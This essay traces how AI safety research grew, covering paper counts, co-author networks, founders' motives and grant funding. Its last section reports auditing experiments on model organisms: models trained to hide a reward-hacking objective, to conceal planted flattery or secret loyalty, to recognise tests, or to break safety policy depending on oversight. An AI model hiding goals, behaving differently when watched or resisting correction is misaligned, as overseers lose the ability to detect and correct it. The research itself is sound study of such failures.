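Several groups have sorted thousands of AI safety papers by topic or mapped who wrote them together, since a handful of founding papers can't show what the whole field works on. Their results differ widely, mostly because they define AI safety differently and look for papers in different places.

### A review of 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to know whether AI safety research is mainly about existential risk, as public debate often assumes. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, on November 1, 2023. A paper matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with building or running a system, such as "model" or "data". The search found 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following citations from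 11 influential papers. They then dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety reason for the work or applied only to one narrow use. They kept 383, about one in seven, and sorted them into eight types of risk.

| Risk type | Typical problem | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Noisy data or unusual inputs cause errors | 110 | 23.2% |
| Lack of monitoring | People can't see how a system works or when it breaks a rule | 72 | 15.2% |
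| System misspecification | Developers choose the wrong requirements or design | 66 | 13.9% |
| Lack of control enforcement | A system pursues goals that people didn't intend | 57 | 12.0% |
| Unsafe exploration | An agent does damage while learning by trial and error | 54 | 11.4% |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters inputs or training data on purpose | 49 | 10.3% |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training | 47 | 9.9% |
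| Undesirable behavior | An agent resists correction or rewrites its own code | 20 | 4.2% |

The 383 papers have 475 labels in total because some papers address more than one risk. Of the papers, 29 percent address noise and outliers and 5 percent address undesirable behavior.

Undesirable behavior is the category closest to classical AI-risk writing. It includes a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong on *corrigibility*, an agent's tendency to accept correction, and a few papers on existential risk. Some classical concerns also appear in other categories. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal, under both undesirable behavior and lack of control enforcement. Even adding every paper on control would raise the total to only 77 labels, or 16 percent. Kasirzadeh wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025)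 that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested ways to reduce a risk.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms tend to appear together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters. The largest was about people and society, with terms related to trust, accountability and health. The second was about safe reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error while keeping it within set limits. The third was about classifiers that cope with noisy data, and the fourth was about adversarial attacks and defenses. They compared the clusters to control theory, reliability engineering and cybersecurity, and took the resemblance as support for their conclusion that AI safety extends an older engineering tradition.

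The founding papers show that computer-security researchers started the work on adversarial attacks. The map of terms could not have established this, because researchers in two fields may use similar words for similar problems without having learned from each other. For example, someone who studies mislabeled training data has something in common with an engineer who tests aircraft parts, but may never have read about aviation.

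### How the search affected the result

In statistics, "robust" has long described methods that outliers don't affect much, so a search for the word will find many papers on noise and outliers. These formed the largest category in the review. One of them, from the *Journal of Process Control*, is about making predictions from data that contain outliers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh included a paper only if it also had a safety motivation. But their search had no terms for interpretability or evaluation, so it could find a paper on either subject only if the paper also mentioned safety, robustness or alignment.

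Mechanistic interpretability was the main method in only 21 of the 383 papers, or 5.5 percent. The search ended before the large sparse-autoencoder studies of 2024, and it didn't cover the forums where much interpretability work appeared. By following citations, the search did find some unreviewed work, including Anthropic's 2022 report on induction heads.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later enlarged their sample in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They added 1,397 papers by individual researchers and 35 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and MIRI, which brought the total to 1,780 papers dated up to July 2025. The most frequent risk was now system misspecification, especially poor modeling choices, overfitting and faulty benchmarks. The two rankings aren't strictly comparable, because the categories had changed and one author sorted the new papers from titles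 and abstracts alone. Still, noise and outliers no longer ranked first when the sample included more work from AI safety organizations, so the search probably explains much of why they ranked first in the earlier review.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also classified papers by their usefulness for safety, regardless of their authors' intentions. Their most-cited examples on adversarial attacks are the papers by Goodfellow and colleagues and by Mądry and colleagues, neither of which cited any work on AI risk. It is reasonable to include them in a survey of safety research, but their inclusion can't show whether they began as safety research.

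### Counts by subfield

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has published much larger counts. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines the field as research on ensuring that AI systems work as intended "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This covers robustness, explainability, and real-world testing, so a study of blurred photographs would count. The definition normally leaves out research agendas, probably including Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda for MIRI.

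ETO trained a classifier to apply this definition and ran it on English-language AI articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the classifier found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. ETO's *AI safety*, which uses more recent data, attributes 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 to authors at American organizations. That is 21 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000.

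ETO doesn't divide its safety articles by subfield, but it counts articles on one subfield, adversarial machine learning, separately. ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* reports 8,984 articles with authors at Chinese organizations, or 27 percent of the total, which implies about 33,000 articles from 2019 to 2024. ETO doesn't report how many of these are also among its safety articles, so one total can't be subtracted from the other. The ten organizations with the most articles on adversarial machine learning are all in China or Singapore. American output fell by 9 percent over the period, while Chinese output doubled. Much of the subject's growth thus took place far from the institutes where Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked, although an author's employer is weak evidence of the author's motives.

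A 2026 post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, gives a breakdown by subfield. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. It counted 2,328 papers on AI safety, or 4.2 percent. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

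| Subfield | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 55 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
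| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Eight others | 151 | 6% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Agent foundations, the subject of most of MIRI's 2014 agenda, accounts for about one paper in 86. Classical AI-risk writing may have had more influence than these counts reflect, because the classical authors rarely wrote for these conferences and a small literature can influence a large one.

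These counts also depend on the definition of AI safety. The language model classed papers as AI safety if they concerned advanced AI or misalignment, and put general work on reliability and explainability in another class. This left only nine safety papers in 2019, the year Ilyas and colleagues published their study of non-robust features at one of these conferences. A list of adversarial-example preprints kept by the researcher Nicholas Carlini reached 13,697 entries by September 2025, and a continuation hosted by Waseda University added 2,806 over the following year. The three conferences publish only part of that literature, but that alone cannot explain the gap between 298 and more than 16,000.

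Classifying papers by title and abstract alone creates errors in the other direction. For example, a classifier would probably file MMLU under general capabilities, even though its authors were concerned about AI risk.

The post's authors also searched the full texts of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve for ties to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, and found them in about 600. In 2019 the figure was 5 of 9, too few papers to establish a trend. In 2026 it was 150 of 954, which leaves five papers in six without a known tie. The authors estimate that they missed about 10 percent of the affiliations with safety organizations, but even doubling the number of ties would leave most of the 2026 papers outside the organized safety community. The affiliations don't show whether these researchers took up the subject because of that community's arguments or because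 language models had become popular and had obvious faults.

### Co-authors in safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller examined whether safety researchers work with people in AI ethics, who study problems such as bias, privacy and accountability. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then scored each author by the keywords in all of that author's papers and drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

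They found that 83.1 percent of the links stayed within safety or within ethics. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers alone. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the fields counts once in the overall total but also counts in each field's total. For example, if 469 of 1,000 links join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 cross between the fields, then 831 of the 1,000 stay within a field, compared with 469 of the 638 that involve a safety researcher and 362 of the 531 that involve an ethics researcher.

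- Overall: (469 + 362) / 1,000 = 83.1 percent
- Safety: 469 / (469 + 169) = 73.5 percent
- Ethics: 362 / (362 + 169) = 68.2 percent

The 169 links between fields count once in the overall calculation but appear in both of the other calculations. If these researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half the links would have been within a field.

However, the method exaggerates the division. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count toward both of their scores, which makes their labels more alike. Someone whose papers contain only safety keywords can't be linked to someone whose papers contain only ethics keywords, because their joint paper would have to belong to both groups. So every link between the two fields involves at least one author who has used both kinds of keyword. Such authors make up 51 percent of the network, so Roytburg and Miller go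 too far when they describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people focused exclusively on one field.

Their other measurements suggest a milder separation. They counted the pairs of authors connected by a chain of five or fewer links. Such chains connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5 percent when they assigned the labels at random. But only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics were connected, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

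The division matters most for evaluation, which took methods from both groups. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "red teaming" and "dangerous capabilities evaluation", while their ethics keywords include "fairness metrics" and "algorithmic audit". The keywords can therefore place two researchers who use the same statistics in different fields, because one measures how much a model helps with weapons and the other measures racial bias. Roytburg and Miller call the two fields' empirical standards "almost entirely disjoint". But Shevlane and colleagues drew on Raji's work on audits, and a co-author network doesn't record such borrowing.

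Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found more common ground when they compared their 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Researchers in both groups wrote about inflated benchmarks, unsuitable measures and test questions that leak into training data. Ethics researchers were mostly concerned with fair outcomes, and safety researchers with misuse, reliability and loss of control.

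### What a count would need to settle ancestry

Counting the papers on a subject reveals little about its origin. METR's time horizon, for example, draws on a post by Richard Ngo and on item response theory. A count of safety papers at conferences since 2019 would miss both the post and the theory's founding work, however many later papers used the method.

To trace methods, a count would have to select papers by technique, for example every paper that uses adversarial training or sparse autoencoders, whether or not it mentions safety. It would have to start early enough to include Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on vision and the 2004 research on spam filters and, for evaluation, Spearman's work in 1904. It would also have to include forum posts, company reports and books, not just conference papers.

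Researchers would then have to record why each paper is cited. A paper may cite Bostrom to explain why a problem matters and Olshausen to explain how an algorithm works, but an ordinary citation count includes both without distinguishing them. Once researchers had recorded these purposes, they could calculate what share of the borrowed techniques came from classical AI-risk writing. They would also need to check missing citations by hand, to separate independent discoveries, like that of Szegedy and colleagues, from ideas that authors picked up through other papers.

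Even this count would cover only the motives that authors wrote down. To find the others, researchers would have to link the papers to interviews, letters and grant applications from when the authors chose their subjects.

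## What founders' testimony, careers and grants show

In November 2019 the AI-risk researcher Evan Hubinger explained in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) how Olah thought interpretability could make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer. AGI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. In a footnote, Hubinger mentioned the dog-recognition circuit that Olah and colleagues published four months later in *Zoom In*. Olah therefore had a detailed safety argument for his work before *Zoom In* came out, although the paper does not mention AI risk.

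### Olah's reasons for studying neural networks

Hubinger listed four benefits that Olah expected from interpretability, starting with the one Olah thought most important.

1. **Auditing.** Developers could inspect a model before releasing it and start again if it had learned something dangerous.
2. **Deliberate design.** Researchers who understood why their models worked could rely less on trial and error.
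3. **Feedback on reasoning.** Developers could train a model on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself.
4. **Microscope AI.** People could study what a model had learned about the world and act on that knowledge themselves, instead of letting the model act.

Olah's team at OpenAI was already practicing audits. One researcher would alter a network, for instance by making it label any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. A colleague then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

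Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah replied underneath that it was a pretty accurate description of his views. Olah wrote that if the ideas seemed new to alignment researchers, the credit belonged less to him than to a separate intellectual community around *Distill*, an online journal he had founded to publish clear explanations of machine learning. He said that the idea of microscope AI owed a great deal to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term. He added that some members of the *Distill* community would disagree with his views on safety.

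The reply is good evidence that the ideas developed outside AI-risk circles. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists his belief that very strong interpretability is possible at all as one of his biggest differences from many people in AI safety, so he is unlikely to have learned it from them. But Olah was partly being modest. He compared the community's contribution with his own, not with Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's, and he credited it with ideas, not with his reasons for caring about them.

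Olah described his earlier motives in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. In 2012 he received a Thiel Fellowship of $100,000 to work on whatever he wanted, and he spent about a year on 3D printing. Then, soon after AlexNet's victory, he took part in a seminar in Toronto where Nielsen was trying out material for a textbook on neural networks. He became obsessed with the fact that neural networks could do things nobody knew how to program, and that nobody knew how they did them.

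By then Olah was already friends with Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic. In 2012 or 2013 the two had dinner with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and later of Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder of AI safety research. Karnofsky told Olah that his 3D-printing project didn't seem valuable. When the interviewer asked whether Karnofsky had also encouraged him to take up machine learning, Olah said, "No, not at all." He had become excited about it for other reasons. He then joined Google Brain, a research group of about 30 people. When he tried to discuss effective altruism there, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways of doing good, his colleagues were mostly confused.

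Olah's writing from the time supports his account. In a 2015 essay on visualizing what networks represent, he compared the network to a telescope and the data to the stars. He wrote that people learn something about the telescope by using it, but that the remarkable thing is what they learn about the stars.

The interview's audience also makes Olah's account more credible. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems, including AI risk. Its listeners would have welcomed a story that began with concern about AI, but Olah talked mainly about curiosity. Still, he was recalling events from eight or nine years earlier, and small details changed between tellings. He described Amodei as a graduate student at the time, but in a later conversation among Anthropic's founders he thought Amodei had been a postdoc.

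By 2021 Olah had several motives for working on interpretability. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he hoped that it would catch dangerous models, and he also disliked the idea of a safe future in which people no longer understood the world around them. He distrusted attempts to work out the nature of the safety problem in advance and preferred to study real systems. The classical authors had mostly relied on such attempts, since they had no advanced systems to study.

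Olah also attended a conference with classical authors before 2016, according to Dylan Matthews's recollection. Matthews, then a journalist at *Vox*, went to an effective-altruism conference in the summer of 2015 and was surprised by how much of it concerned AI risk. Bostrom and Soares spoke on the main panel with Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Matthews recalled in 2026 that he had talked there to "a guy doing AI stuff at Google named Chris Olah".

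Olah could therefore have heard the classical arguments by 2015, but he had taken up neural networks two or three years earlier. Matthews didn't report what Olah told him. He was also writing eleven years later, as an employee of the renamed Open Philanthropy, to explain why he had been wrong to dismiss these people, so he would naturally remember the attendees who became famous.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

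In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues tried to connect concern about advanced AI with ordinary machine learning. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended, harmful behavior resulting from poor design. Two of their five problems concern an AI system with the wrong objective. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its objective doesn't penalize that, or it might cover its camera so that it sees no mess. The other three concern supervision that is impractical to provide often, safe exploration, and conditions unlike those in training.

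"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not include interpretability or adversarial attacks among its five problems. Amodei and colleagues treated transparency and security as related topics on which other researchers had already done substantial work. Olah was already working on interpretability when he co-wrote the paper.

Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground the discussion in real machine-learning research. He was criticizing writing like Bostrom's, but he was also responding to it.

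Some of Anthropic's founders later discussed how "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came about. One called it "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers didn't take safety seriously at the time, so the authors collected problems that their colleagues would accept as reasonable, often from the existing literature, and recruited credible co-authors at several institutions. This founder had talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper. The founder thought that the choice of problems hadn't held up well and that the paper mattered more for building consensus. Another founder, who wanted to help with AI safety in 2016, remembered hearing that the work required great skill in decision theory, one of the main topics on MIRI's agenda.

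These recollections come from people whose company benefits from a long record of concern about safety. But they also admit that the paper's problems haven't aged well, which doesn't flatter them, and Olah's announcement from 2016 shows the same wish to make safety respectable. The episode confirms Critch and Krueger's suspicion that researchers who worry about catastrophe may present their work as addressing smaller problems. For technical papers published after 2016, an ordinary introduction is therefore weak evidence that the researchers had only ordinary motives.

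### Two communities that interpret language models

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways.

| Definition | What counts as mechanistic |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community |
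| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models |

For example, recording which sentences activate a neuron is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one, because it doesn't test what the neuron causes. The two cultural definitions depend on who did the research or what field it belongs to, regardless of method.

The cultural definitions arose because two communities studied the same models. Language-processing researchers were publishing detailed analyses of neural networks by 2016. In 2018 they started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, and in 2020 their main conference gave interpretability its own track. They used probes, attention patterns, the geometry of representations and experiments on single neurons. Computer-vision researchers mostly highlighted the pixels that affected a model's answer, so Olah's circuits were new in their field. When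 his group moved to language models in 2021, language-processing researchers already had similar goals and methods.

Many later newcomers came from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning altogether. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that arguments about existential risk often attracted these newcomers, who hoped that a deeper understanding of language models would reduce the risk. Until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publication because they feared it would help others build more dangerous systems. As a result, many language-processing researchers didn't know that the newcomers' community existed.

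The communities clashed when the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The boundaries of what counted as mechanistic could be arbitrary. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, included activation patching but excluded ROME, a method that uses patching to edit what a model has learned. He also credited patching to the ROME paper, although Vig, Geiger and their colleagues had used it two years earlier. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the newcomers replied to critics that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

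Saphra and Wiegreffe give the best available account of how concern about AI risk changed the field, but it calls for caution because both had worked in the older community and much of their evidence for the clash consists of social-media posts. They also assigned papers to the newer community if the lead authors had entered the field through it or through the associated alignment community, so their finding that this community came from AI safety is partly a result of their definition. The definition doesn't explain why the field grew so quickly, however, and they credit the newcomers with its popularity while criticizing their scholarship.

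By 2024 many language-processing researchers had adopted the newer community's label, "mechanistic interpretability", partly for the funding. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote a year later that academics had not broadly taken up the term, while Barez and colleagues describe previously scattered communities as increasingly converging under it. Some people in the alignment community doubt that mechanistic interpretability reduces catastrophic risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that if this view prevails, many researchers may leave and some of the funding could disappear, but others will probably continue the work.

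### Grants and training for interpretability

Olah helped decide what some of the money should pay for by writing *Interpretability*, the section on his field in Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals on aligning AI. He asked for work toward turning trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated. Applicants had a reason to describe their research as safety work, whatever had first interested them in it.

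Open Philanthropy awarded $15,700,072 in this round, which also covered forecasting risks and improving human feedback. The interpretability grants all went to university researchers: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse. Open Philanthropy later gave Northeastern University another $562,128 for Bau's research on language models. Recipients of the human-feedback grants included Samuel Bowman, who had helped create GLUE, and Yoav Artzi, one of the language researchers who had said publicly that some of the newcomers' work wasn't new.

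Training programs, by contrast, brought in people who might otherwise never have entered the field. The best known is MATS, which began in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key point of entry for researchers from outside machine learning. Its early students spent two months researching alignment problems under a mentor. Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for it in three grants through the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. According to Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program*, Open Philanthropy also gave $223,569 toward ARENA, a course that teaches machine-learning skills to people interested in AI safety.

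### Founders and funders of robustness research

The founders of robustness research said little about AI risk when they started. Goodfellow made the clearest early statement in February 2017, more than three years after he helped discover adversarial examples. He and several co-authors wrote on OpenAI's website that adversarial examples were a concrete problem in AI safety that researchers could address in the short term. They also mentioned the harder problem of getting agents far more intelligent than people to behave as intended, and pointed out that even simple algorithms already did surprising things. The wording resembles the title of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei and colleagues had published eight months earlier. Goodfellow may have believed this all along, but he was also writing for an organization whose stated purpose was to make advanced AI safe.

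Others became involved with AI risk later. Two of Szegedy's co-authors, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, helped found OpenAI in 2015, and in 2023 Sutskever began co-leading its team on controlling AI much smarter than people. Mądry took charge of OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks the same year, six years after his paper on adversarial training. Szegedy moved on to automated mathematical reasoning, and Biggio has continued to describe adversarial machine learning as a branch of computer security. None of these careers shows that AI risk motivated the original papers. Sutskever and Mądry could equally have become more worried about powerful AI because they saw how easily neural networks fail.

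By 2019, Open Philanthropy was funding robustness research because of its concern about advanced AI. Its early grants included $1,111,000 in December 2019 for the students of Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That grant covered several subjects, including robustness, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. The awards below were for robustness or machine-learning security alone. Good Ventures, a foundation, finances much of Open Philanthropy's giving.

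| Researcher | Institution | Total | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | University of Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel | University of Tübingen | $590,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Bethge | University of Tübingen | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley, then Carnegie Mellon | $431,064 | Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy |
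| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $379,000 | Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | University of Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
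| Matthias Hein | University of Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr | Stanford | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |

These awards total about $6.5 million. Xie's first grant dates from January 2021. The grants to Santurkar and Jia, and Raghunathan's first, date from August 2021. Open Philanthropy also gave $2,351 to Steinhardt and three others for the technology costs of a study of unforeseen attacks.

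In most of the grant announcements, Open Philanthropy gives the same reason, that robustness research is "a means to improve AI safety". It explained the gift for Boneh and Tramèr most fully. It considered work on worst-case performance a promising way to ensure that models do the right thing in general, and not only in familiar situations. It also thought highly of Tramèr, then a doctoral student. The announcements don't show whether the recipients shared these reasons.

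The money mostly went to people already in the field. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras wrote the 2017 paper on adversarial training with two coauthors. The grants to them can't have caused the field's early growth, because researchers had already proposed more than fifty defenses by 2018. The grants may have changed what the three did next or helped them train students. If a graduate student costs $100,000 a year, $6.5 million would pay for 65 years of student work.

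Open Philanthropy also ran a fellowship for doctoral students, whose stated aim was to build a community as well as support research. Adam Gleave, a 2022 fellow, had shown that one AI agent can defeat another by behaving in ways that confuse it. Gleave also worked on learning people's values, a subject much closer to classical AI-risk writing.

Catherine Olsson's career shows how closely robustness and interpretability became connected. In 2018 she, Goodfellow, Christiano and others proposed a contest in which attackers could use any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle, not just slightly altered ones. She then investigated many of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, and later led the work on induction heads at Anthropic. Aleksandar Makelov, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on adversarial training, later published research on sparse autoencoders.

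### Founders and funders of dangerous-capability evaluation

The founders of dangerous-capability evaluation were concerned about AI risk from the start. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and led research on aligning language models at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, who started the center's evaluation team, had also worked on alignment at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy supported the center in 2022. The evaluation team later became METR, whose largest early commitment was about $17 million, pledged in 2024 by the Audacious Project, a group of donors organized by TED. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though some give it free access.

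The British government created a task force on advanced AI in 2023 and gave it £100 million. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just written a newspaper essay warning of a race to build "God-like AI", chaired it, and Christiano and Bengio joined its advisory board. That November the task force became the AI Safety Institute. The government was now paying for research that philanthropists had largely funded until then, and people who worried about AI risk helped decide what the institute would test.

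The American institute had more direct ties to both AI-risk writing and earlier work outside it. The government placed it inside NIST, the agency that had run the speech-recognition contests of the 1980s, and in 2024 appointed Christiano its head of AI safety. In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names and put more emphasis on national security. The institutes' stated motives are particularly hard to interpret because a government may present the same test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon as protection against catastrophe, crime or a foreign rival, depending on who holds office.

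### Ancestry of each program

The table gives the earliest dates for which there is good evidence of a connection with concern about AI risk, though private motives may be older. Only some of the connections lead directly to the classical authors, since many of the people involved learned about AI risk from colleagues, forums or later writing.

| Program | Method | Motive | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
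| Adversarial robustness | From security, optimization and machine learning | Some researchers, from 2017 | From 2019 or earlier |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Mostly from vision, language processing, statistics and neuroscience | Olah by 2019; many newcomers from 2021 | OpenAI from 2018; training programs and large grants from 2021 |
| General benchmarks and audits | From measurement science, language processing and social science | Some benchmark authors, from 2020 | Limited |
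| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Mostly from earlier testing, with some new threat scenarios from AI-risk writing | From the start, in 2022 | Philanthropy from 2022, governments from 2023 |

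## Experiments on whether these methods help with AI-risk problems

Classical AI-risk writers worried about AI systems that would hide their goals, behave well only during tests, or resist being switched off. Researchers can now give models such faults on purpose and measure how often a method exposes them. They call these models *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Because the researchers know which fault they planted, they can check whether each of the method's answers is right.

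### The hidden-objectives audit

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) described the best-known of these experiments in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. It also began to exploit others that were described only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, and this led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe.

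Four teams looked for anything worrying in a model without knowing that it had a hidden objective. Three of them could examine the model's weights and activations and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

That difference is weaker evidence than it seems. If access made no difference and one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The successful teams also had two advantages, one of which was a collection of documents describing the behavior they were looking for. They used sparse autoencoders, but they also questioned the model and analyzed its training data. Samuel Marks later wrote that searching the data by meaning, without interpretability tools, was a good baseline. He took this mainly as a sign that the task needed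 interpretability less than it had seemed to. Robert Wiblin, summarizing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, accurately reported that the teams with sparse autoencoders won, but did not mention that they also had the documents.

The experiment shows that auditors with full access can find a hidden goal in a model of this kind. Most of the tools they used came from outside AI-risk writing, where the question originated.

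### Auditing without the training data

A 2026 experiment separated the two kinds of access using a method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model reads an activation and writes a description of it. A second model reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like other autoencoders, but uses a passage of English instead of a list of feature strengths.

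Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a new round of the auditing game. Auditors without access to the training data found the model's hidden motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and less than 3 percent of the time without them. This is better evidence that looking inside a model helps than the 2025 result was, although most attempts with NLAs still failed.

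NLAs may also help with a problem that worried Bostrom, that a system might behave well only during tests. Anthropic used them to look for signs that Claude had identified its situation as a test. It found such signs in 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark and in less than 1 percent of real conversations.

The descriptions often contain false statements. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) quotes researchers who found that nearly every description contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. The researchers had little confidence in claims that nobody can check, which are the ones an auditor needs most.

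*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) could explain a model's mistake. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was given 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. If the model got the last question wrong, the NLA's description had to reveal whether the square had misled it. Using activations from several layers and rewarding true statements near the end of training improved NLAs on most of the paper's tests, but not on this one. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. That would be a serious limit for auditors, who want to know how a model would behave if nobody were testing it.

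NLAs differ from most methods in these experiments because safety researchers invented them to answer an AI-risk question. NLAs still depend on older ideas about autoencoders and on language models good enough to write the descriptions.

### Larger tests with planted behavior

Testing auditing tools on one hidden objective can't show how well they work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation about what was wrong, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

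With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which used another language model to produce many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model. Steering the models toward honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent. Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests, but the agent used them too rarely or couldn't tell the evidence from noise.

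Even a successful interpretability tool may only have found what the model would have revealed if asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using simple rules about ten pieces of information. In one scenario, whether a model broke a safety policy could depend on the level of oversight, whether logging was on and how risky the action seemed. Some models explained their rules truthfully, some gave no explanation and some gave a confident false one. A language model then saw ten decisions, sometimes with the tool's output, and predicted the others.

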